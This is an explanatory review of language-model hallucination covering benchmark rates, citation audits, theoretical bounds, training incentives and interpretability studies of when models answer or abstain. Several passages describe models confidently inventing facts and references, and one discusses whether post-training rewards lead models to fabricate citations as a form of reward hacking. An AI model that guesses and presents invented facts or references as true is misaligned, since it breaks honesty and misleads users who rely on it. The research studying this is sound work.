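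A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned something. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 38. Its rate is 12 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 24%. If it then learns the answers to 29 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 79 right and still gets 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Its rate is now 12 out of 21, or 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of just 4%. The board's summary does not list its accuracy, but the other figures limit it. Settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on net score, the lowest of them at 64, so Argon cannot have scored above 64. Writing $c$ now for the percentage correct,

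$$c-0.04\,(100-c)\le 64\quad\Rightarrow\quad c\le 65.4$$

Argon answers at most about 65% of the questions correctly and gets between 1% and 4% wrong. The table compares these figures with those of two hypothetical models, one that knows very little and one that declines every question.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of non-correct responses | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
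| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 65% | 1% to 4% | 4% | at most 64 |
| Imaginary small model | 5% | 7.6% | 8% | −2.6 |
| Model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Which of the two real models is better depends on how much harm an error does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. Argon is better only if a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, and that threshold assumes Argon's accuracy is as high as it can be. If its accuracy is lower, the threshold is higher. Errors in medicine or law may well be that harmful. Someone who checks every answer would probably prefer Fable.

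A low rate alone means little, as the imaginary small model shows. It gives more wrong answers than right ones, yet its rate of 8% is far below Fable's 57%. Real small models also do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. On an earlier board from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that when the benchmark launched in 2025, a model that refused every question would have come fourth of 36 on net score. The most cautious real model at the time still attempted 42% of the questions.

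Readers and journalists easily mistake the denominator of a hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of answers that were not correct, and 88% of those is about 40% of all answers.

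### Rates over time

When the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered slightly more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, the best net score was 33.

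Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from a revised test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, with ambiguous questions fixed and those that had become too easy removed. The company warns against comparing the two versions directly, but most models score lower on the new one, so the change of test cannot explain the improvement.

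These rates are also a poor guide to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many companies and deliberately kept the set difficult, so a model that gets 12% wrong here could make far fewer errors on ordinary questions. A product with web search could also look up many of the answers. But ordinary users rarely tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, as the benchmark's prompt does. Kalai and colleagues argue that without that instruction models tend to guess, because training and most tests reward guessing.

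### When the model has a document

Hallucination rates can be far lower on tests that supply a document. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% in October 2025 on an older leaderboard from the company Vectara, where models summarised a text they were given. The 88% rate for Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro came from hard questions without any source, and it excluded the questions the model got right. Because the two tests measure different things, these rates don't show that Google's models became over a hundred times worse.

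Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (2025) separately tests how well models answer from a supplied document, recall facts from their own weights, use web search and answer questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%, when the suite came out in December 2025. That score averages four very different tasks, so the remaining 31.2% is not a hallucination rate.

Newer tests use long professional files instead of short articles, and they differ in what they penalise. Artificial Analysis runs one with 60 questions on long medical records, in which an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record. An addition that the record neither supports nor rules out could therefore go unpenalised. Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test, its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, in which models draft documents for 120 legal tasks. A draft with any material hallucination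 gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

By contrast, the judge in the company's test on long PDFs receives only the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, without the PDF. It can check whether the answer contains a required figure, but it can't reliably check whether the rest of the answer came from the document. A high score would therefore be evidence of useful work but only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

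### Audits of references

Hallucinations are easier to count in references because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, through interfaces without web search, and collected 69,557 citations. Naser classed between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) of each model's citations as hallucinated. In a control condition, the models answered questions on the same topics without being asked for references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation.

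The headline rates are almost certainly too high. Naser's software searched three scholarly databases and scored each citation from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for the rest. It classed anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58% of these citations scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for a sample of 75 in that range, it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. In most of the remaining citations, the model had garbled a real title. Only 6% of the citations originally classed as hallucinated, or about 2.5% of all the citations the models produced, resembled no known publication.

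Claude 4.5 Haiku stays near the bottom on the looser count too, in ninth place. It probably did much better on AA-Omniscience because the two studies set different tasks. Artificial Analysis told models to abstain unless they were confident, and Haiku often did. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Naser asked for references, and the rate covers only the references that a model wrote, so it leaves out abstentions. A model with little knowledge that is good at declining will do well on the first task and badly on the second. GPT-5-mini offered about half as many references as Haiku. These ten models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the results do not carry over to the current leaders.

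Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published since 2020 in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Software searched two large databases for each cited title and found matches for 95.1%. A language model then filtered out items that were not academic works, the software searched again using cleaned-up titles, and a Google Scholar search resolved some of the remaining references.

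A reference that still has no match may be real but published in an obscure journal, or the software may have misread its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate an overall rate of hallucination rather than labelling individual references. They use the share of unmatched references before 2023, which had been fairly stable, as a baseline for ordinary errors, and attribute the later excess to language models. If 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now, they would estimate that 0.4% are hallucinated.

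By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections for 2025.

The baseline method would be misleading if something else had made references harder to match after 2022, but Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and in individual papers that showed more of these signs. These are only correlations, but a change in the databases would not easily produce them. The figure may well be too low, since the method only detects titles that do not exist and misses real papers cited for things they do not contain.

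Most of the damage comes from many papers that each contain a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some, but no more than a tenth, of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Many authors seem to accept a handful of suggested references without checking them. Reviewers do not catch many either. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

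### Better models, more invented references

According to a replication study by Queen and Zou, the newest models rarely invent references. This is compatible with a rising number in the literature. The share of invented references in published papers is roughly a product of three things:

$$\text{share taken from models}\times\text{share of those that are invented}\times\text{share of inventions that authors miss}$$

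Invented references can become more common in published work even as models invent them less often, if authors rely on models more. As a hypothetical example, suppose authors take 1% of their references from models, models invent 20% of these, and authors miss half of the inventions. Then 0.1% of all published references are invented. If models improve until they invent only 5%, but authors now take 10% of their references from them and still miss half of the inventions, the share rises to 0.25%. The effect could be even stronger in practice, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a tool.

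The audit's data ends in August 2025, before any current model existed, and authors may have used a system months before posting their papers. Many people use free or small models even when better ones are available, and newer models are not always better. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude 4.5 Haiku did somewhat worse than its predecessor.

Authors can also spread invented references without using a model themselves. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works on Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. An author who copies such an entry, or who looks it up and trusts it because it is listed, adds another citation to a nonexistent paper.

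### Hallucinations in court

Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a top law firm admitted that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. In another case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate him, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

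The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that involve AI-generated hallucinations, mostly invented precedents. Calculating a hallucination rate from it would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The database also depends on a judge or an opponent noticing the problem. A rise in the number of cases can therefore result from wider use of AI, closer checking or worse models.

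## Why training leads models to state falsehoods

When a model gives a wrong birthday, cites a nonexistent paper or invents a court precedent, its output resembles a true statement of the same kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a base model a tendency to produce such plausible falsehoods, even if every document it learns from is true. They also argue that post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that answer, so developers have little reason to train for it. Theorems support the claim about pretraining. The claim about post-training is an argument about incentives, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

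### Generating text and classifying it

The theorems compare writing a valid text with recognising one. Kalai and colleagues show how to turn any language model into a classifier that sorts texts into valid and invalid. They prove that if this classifier is often wrong, the model must also generate errors.

Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and write $|V|$ and $|E|$ for their sizes. In the classification test, half the texts come from the same source as the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. The classifier answers "valid" whenever the model gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

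$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Tossing a coin would give 1/2.
- $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

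The model in the birthday example gives each of 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date because none reaches it. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

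The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. The model generates each false text above the threshold with probability greater than $1/|E|$, while the test includes it with probability only $1/(2|E|)$. Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true texts it rejects. If 30% of training text lies there, these mistakes make up 15% of the test, because half the test is true texts. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own output below the threshold. Little of that output can be true, because there are few true texts and the model gives each of these a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the classification error.

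No step uses any property of the network, which is why the result is not specific to transformers.

The inequality allows an error rate of zero when $\delta$ is large, which happens when a model's output is distributed differently from the training text. A model that always says "I don't know" meets this condition and makes no errors, as does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But a large $\delta$ doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time has a $\delta$ of 1.

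### Facts that follow no pattern

In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two ways of labelling pet photos. A program can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but no program could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo. Spelling, which large models rarely get wrong, is like the first task, while stating a stranger's birthday is like the second.

To analyse such cases, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. A question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. If $S$ is the set of singletons and $N$ the number of training examples, the singleton rate is

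$$\text{sr}=\frac{|S|}{N}$$

This rate estimates how much is missing from the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data.

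It is easy to misread this as a claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong. In the proof, the unavoidable errors concern people who are missing from the data, and the singletons only show how many such people to expect. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

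where $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. Take a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration ($\delta=0$). With a million training examples the third term is 0.118, and the bound is 0.08. With a hundred million examples the third term shrinks to 0.015, and the bound rises to 0.18. With only 100,000 examples the bound is negative and so says nothing. The paper's rule of thumb, that 20% singletons means hallucinating on at least 20% of birthdays, is what the bound approaches for very large datasets.

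The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data and picks random dates for everyone else. With a hundred million examples, its error rate would be at most about 0.20.

The theorem holds even if the training data contains plenty of abstentions. People who write down a birthday generally know it, but a calibrated base model gives a date as often as people do, whether or not it has learned the right one. If the training text gives answers to 70% of questions about a certain kind of person and "I don't know" to the rest, the model also answers 70% of such questions about people it has never encountered, and those answers are guesses.

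### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The data were film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

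A slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose. But the slope means the singleton rate alone is a poor estimate of how much a model will hallucinate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when more of the facts were repeated. The theorem also implies that miscalibration can lower the minimum error rate, so they deliberately made models overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times. Late in training, this cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed roughly level, whereas it would have kept improving under normal training.

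The results were less encouraging for two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Late repetition made them hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. The theorem does not predict this effect of timing.

These experiments support the direction of the effect, but they used old, small models and artificial data. They are also not fully independent of the theory. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and affiliations of two of the people who proved the bound.

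### Facts a model can guess

Unlike birthdays, which are close to independent of one another, many facts can be inferred from others. A model that has never read which language a novelist writes in can often infer it from the novelist's name and publisher. For these facts, the singleton bound can overstate the errors. In an earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala (2024) set aside facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, and assumed that all other unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

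Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under this assumption, a model would almost never produce a discovery. A discovery is a true statement that is absent from the training data, and the model could not tell promising unseen statements from absurd ones. Yet language models have recently contributed to several discoveries.

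They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling. Each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. When a model generates statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

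If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one hallucination per discovery. If the chance is one in ten, it produces nine per discovery.

On this account, rare facts in the training data raise the numbers of both hallucinations and discoveries, because they indicate how much remains unseen. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They counted an answer as a discovery if it was exactly right and the problem came from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Increasing the share of these facts consistently led to more discoveries. Removing rare facts to reduce hallucination could therefore make a model worse at science.

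### Poorly fitting models and false data

A model can also make errors about facts that its training data states many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that invented references seem to be an example. Authors publicise their work, so most papers appear in several places and the singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

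They count this as an error due to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the facts or that training has fitted badly. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability in each. If it always writes "her", it is right about the first sentence and wrong about the second. If it sometimes writes "her" and sometimes "his", it is still wrong half the time on average across the two sentences.

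The general result for questions with $C$ options, one of them correct, is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}(G)$$

Here $\text{opt}(G)$ is the lowest classification error that any model in the family $G$ can achieve. For trigram models on these two sentences it is 1/2, so their error rate is at least 1/2. More data would not help, but a different design such as a transformer would, because its attention can reach back to "She" or "He". Kalai and colleagues also put DeepSeek-V3's letter-counting mistake in this category.

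In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) examined how much repetition a real model needs to reproduce references accurately. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, the model gave more accurate references for those with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale). Accuracy began to change noticeably at around 90 citations, and the model reproduced references almost word for word only above about 1,200.

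Citation counts only roughly indicate how often a paper appears in the training data. The model also chose which papers to list, so they aren't a random sample. Still, these figures suggest that a handful of mentions is often not enough for a model to learn a fact. For facts like these, a model's real error rate could be well above the singleton bound.

False training data adds further errors. The theorems assume that all the data is true, but web text includes myths and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models repeated such falsehoods, and note that post-training has reduced some of them. A model may also give a wrong answer because a prompt is unlike its training text. They give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

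### Calibration after pretraining

All the bounds that contain $\delta$ weaken as calibration gets worse. The term $\delta$ concerns the probabilities a model assigns to complete texts, not whether it writes "I'm 90% sure". A base model could therefore have a $\delta$ of zero and still present a random date as certain.

The requirement is also lenient, because the model only has to match the training distribution at one threshold. Even the model with 365 equally likely birthdays does this. The theorem is stronger as a result, since it covers more models. The direct evidence is less complete, because the GPT-4 measurements cover the probabilities of the letters A to D in multiple-choice tests, not the probabilities of whole texts. Someone with access to the training data could estimate $\delta$ directly by comparing the shares of training text and generated text that lie above the threshold.

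Post-training removes the reason to expect calibration, because reinforcement learning does not train the model to match the distribution of text. The theorem therefore does not show that ChatGPT must hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They therefore disagree with those who argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable.

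Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making models less calibrated is not enough to prevent hallucination. They use the 2024 version of the theory, in which true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Under the theory's assumptions, almost every new statement is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Collecting more data does not solve the problem either, as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

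This result depends heavily on the assumption that Uzunoglu and colleagues reject. For arbitrary facts, though, its practical consequence seems right, which is that miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability towards facts the model has learned or towards abstention.

### Why guessing pays on tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it answers and none if it abstains. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right. The result also applies to models that can search the web, since a search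 sometimes finds nothing.

To find out how common such grading is, they examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in 2025. Nine, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a hallucination. The sample is small, and some less prominent tests reward abstention. AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, appeared two months after the paper.

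The best-known illustration uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on it, and the journal version of their paper repeats the comparison with two prompts. One prompt contained only the questions, and the other added that abstaining would earn nothing, so the models should make their best guess.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
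|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Journal version, question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Journal version, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the original comparison, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The test with the instruction to guess shows that this lead did not come from greater knowledge, because GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models guessed.

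The same figures show that GPT-5-mini chose well when to abstain. When free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. The instruction to guess made it answer a further 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other results stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were correct.

Another experiment in the journal version tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from reducing hallucination. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of the time, with and without a filter. The filter had the model answer each question twice and check whether the answers agreed. If they didn't, the filter replaced the answer with "I don't know".

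| Model | Right, without filter | Right, with filter | Wrong, without filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores, so they could be off by a point. The filter removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Opus 4.5. It also discarded some correct answers, which lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the filter out. Stating the penalty for errors in each question, as the researchers propose, removes this conflict between reducing errors and raising accuracy.

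These results make a good case that accuracy rankings favour models that guess. They are weaker evidence that the rankings cause the guessing, which would require developers either to train on rewards that work like the tests or to choose between models by their test scores. The researchers say that scores influence decisions throughout development, which is plausible, but they do not measure how much. OpenAI replaced o4-mini with a model that scored lower on SimpleQA and declined to answer far more often, so developers do not always choose the model with the higher score.

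The post also argues that a model need not be large to know when to abstain. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

### Rewards or imitation

If rewards teach models to guess, hallucination should increase during the stages of post-training that use rewards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) followed three families of older open models through post-training. Each family had a base model, a version trained on worked examples, a version then trained on preferences between answers, and a final release. Every model answered 900 questions in law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no real source.

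On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final models. Most of the increase came from training on worked examples, before any training on preferences or rewards. Compared with base models, the odds of fabricating were 10 times as high after the worked examples and 17 times as high after preference training, and the last stage made no further difference.

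The low starting point is partly misleading because base models rarely cite anything. One included a citation in only 5% of its replies, compared with 76% for its final version. Naboulsi also found that asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to about 45%.

The exact figures are uncertain. Automatic database checks agreed with a human's labels only 46% of the time, so a language model with web search re-examined the doubtful citations. Without a later correction to this procedure, the 74% figure would be 57%, though the increase would still be large.

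A simple test showed how a careless grader could encourage fabrication. Naboulsi trained a program to predict which replies came from post-trained models, using only surface features of their citations, such as how many there were, without checking whether they existed. In a different family of models, it picked out the post-trained reply 86% of the time, mainly because that reply had more citations.

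But if rewards were responsible, Naboulsi also expected fabrication to rise fastest on obscure sources, where the incentive to bluff is strongest. It did not, and with three more models added, it rose slightly more slowly there than on well-known sources. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible cause but not a proven one, because models that were only following the instruction to cite sources would behave in much the same way. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

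The large effect of worked examples fits an older result. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on facts that were new to them. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucination rates can fall at first and rise later. One possible explanation is that training a model on a worked example containing a fact it does not know teaches it the fact, but also rewards the habit of giving a specific answer when it does not know the answer.

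Incentives may also affect what models learn to imitate. Developers choose the worked examples, and if they keep the sets that lead to the highest accuracy, the examples will tend to show confident answers. Naboulsi's experiment cannot detect this because it compares finished models and does not vary how developers chose the training data.

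## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

Training explains why a model tends to guess, but not what it computes when it does. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for a birthday it had apparently never learned. Saying that it "knew" it didn't know could mean that its activations (the numbers each layer computes during a pass) contained the information that the fact was missing, that this information affected what the model wrote, or that the model could report it when asked. In the models that researchers have examined, the information is usually present and has some effect, but often not enough to prevent a wrong answer. The evidence that models can report it is weaker.

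### Declining by default

In a 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear with one recognisable kind of content, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. They then estimated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened other features and made possible next tokens more or less likely.

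One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku did not recognise the name, and in its usual role as an assistant it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Without the chat formatting, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Haiku learned to guess like this in pretraining and learned to apologise instead in post-training.

Inside the assistant, features related to sport push towards naming a sport, while "can't answer" features push harder towards an apology. The chat format itself activates the "can't answer" features, so they are on for any question unless something suppresses them. Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

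Hallucinations can occur when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for familiar people and known answers, which held back the "can't answer" features. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined to answer.

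Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the strength of the "known answer" features while the model ran:

| Question | Normal reply | Change to "known answer" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, even chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
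| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | A hallucination |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Weakened substantially | Declines |

The changes show that these features affect the answer. But the researchers had to use strengths far above natural levels, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The same explanation would fit DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Kalai, a published researcher whose name the model may have recognised, but the study covers only Haiku.

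A model can also decline to answer when it does know. According to another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, "I don't know" features are more active in a Claude Haiku model when it is playing a small child, even for a question it can normally answer.

### Familiar names in open models

Similar features had already been found in smaller open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four kinds. One feature for unknown items was active for "20 Angry Men" but not for the real film, "12 Angry Men".

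Strengthening the feature for unknown items made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about such items. Removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the feature for known items reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

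Ferrando and colleagues also found a way these features could act. Certain attention heads copy facts about a person or film from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the feature for unknown items reduced the weight even for familiar names.

The base model already had these features, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. But the model's answers about its own knowledge barely reflected this signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew an item, it favoured "yes" even for unknown items, and strengthening or weakening the features changed this only a little.

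A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it was asked for, so the researchers also looked for features that predict wrong answers. The best one in an older Gemma chat model was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Measured before the model began its answer, this feature had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

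Newer models may use such information better. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

### Why the signal to abstain can lose

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer even when their activations contain signs that they shouldn't. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others lacked a document needed for one step of the answer.

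Before the model writes anything, they compare the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin means the model gives the answering token a higher probability than the abstaining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token $e^{3.25}\approx 26$ times as probable. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

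The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate closed. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promote abstention. In the median model, about 5% of the parts fell into one of these two groups. The parts that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse the existing tendency to answer.

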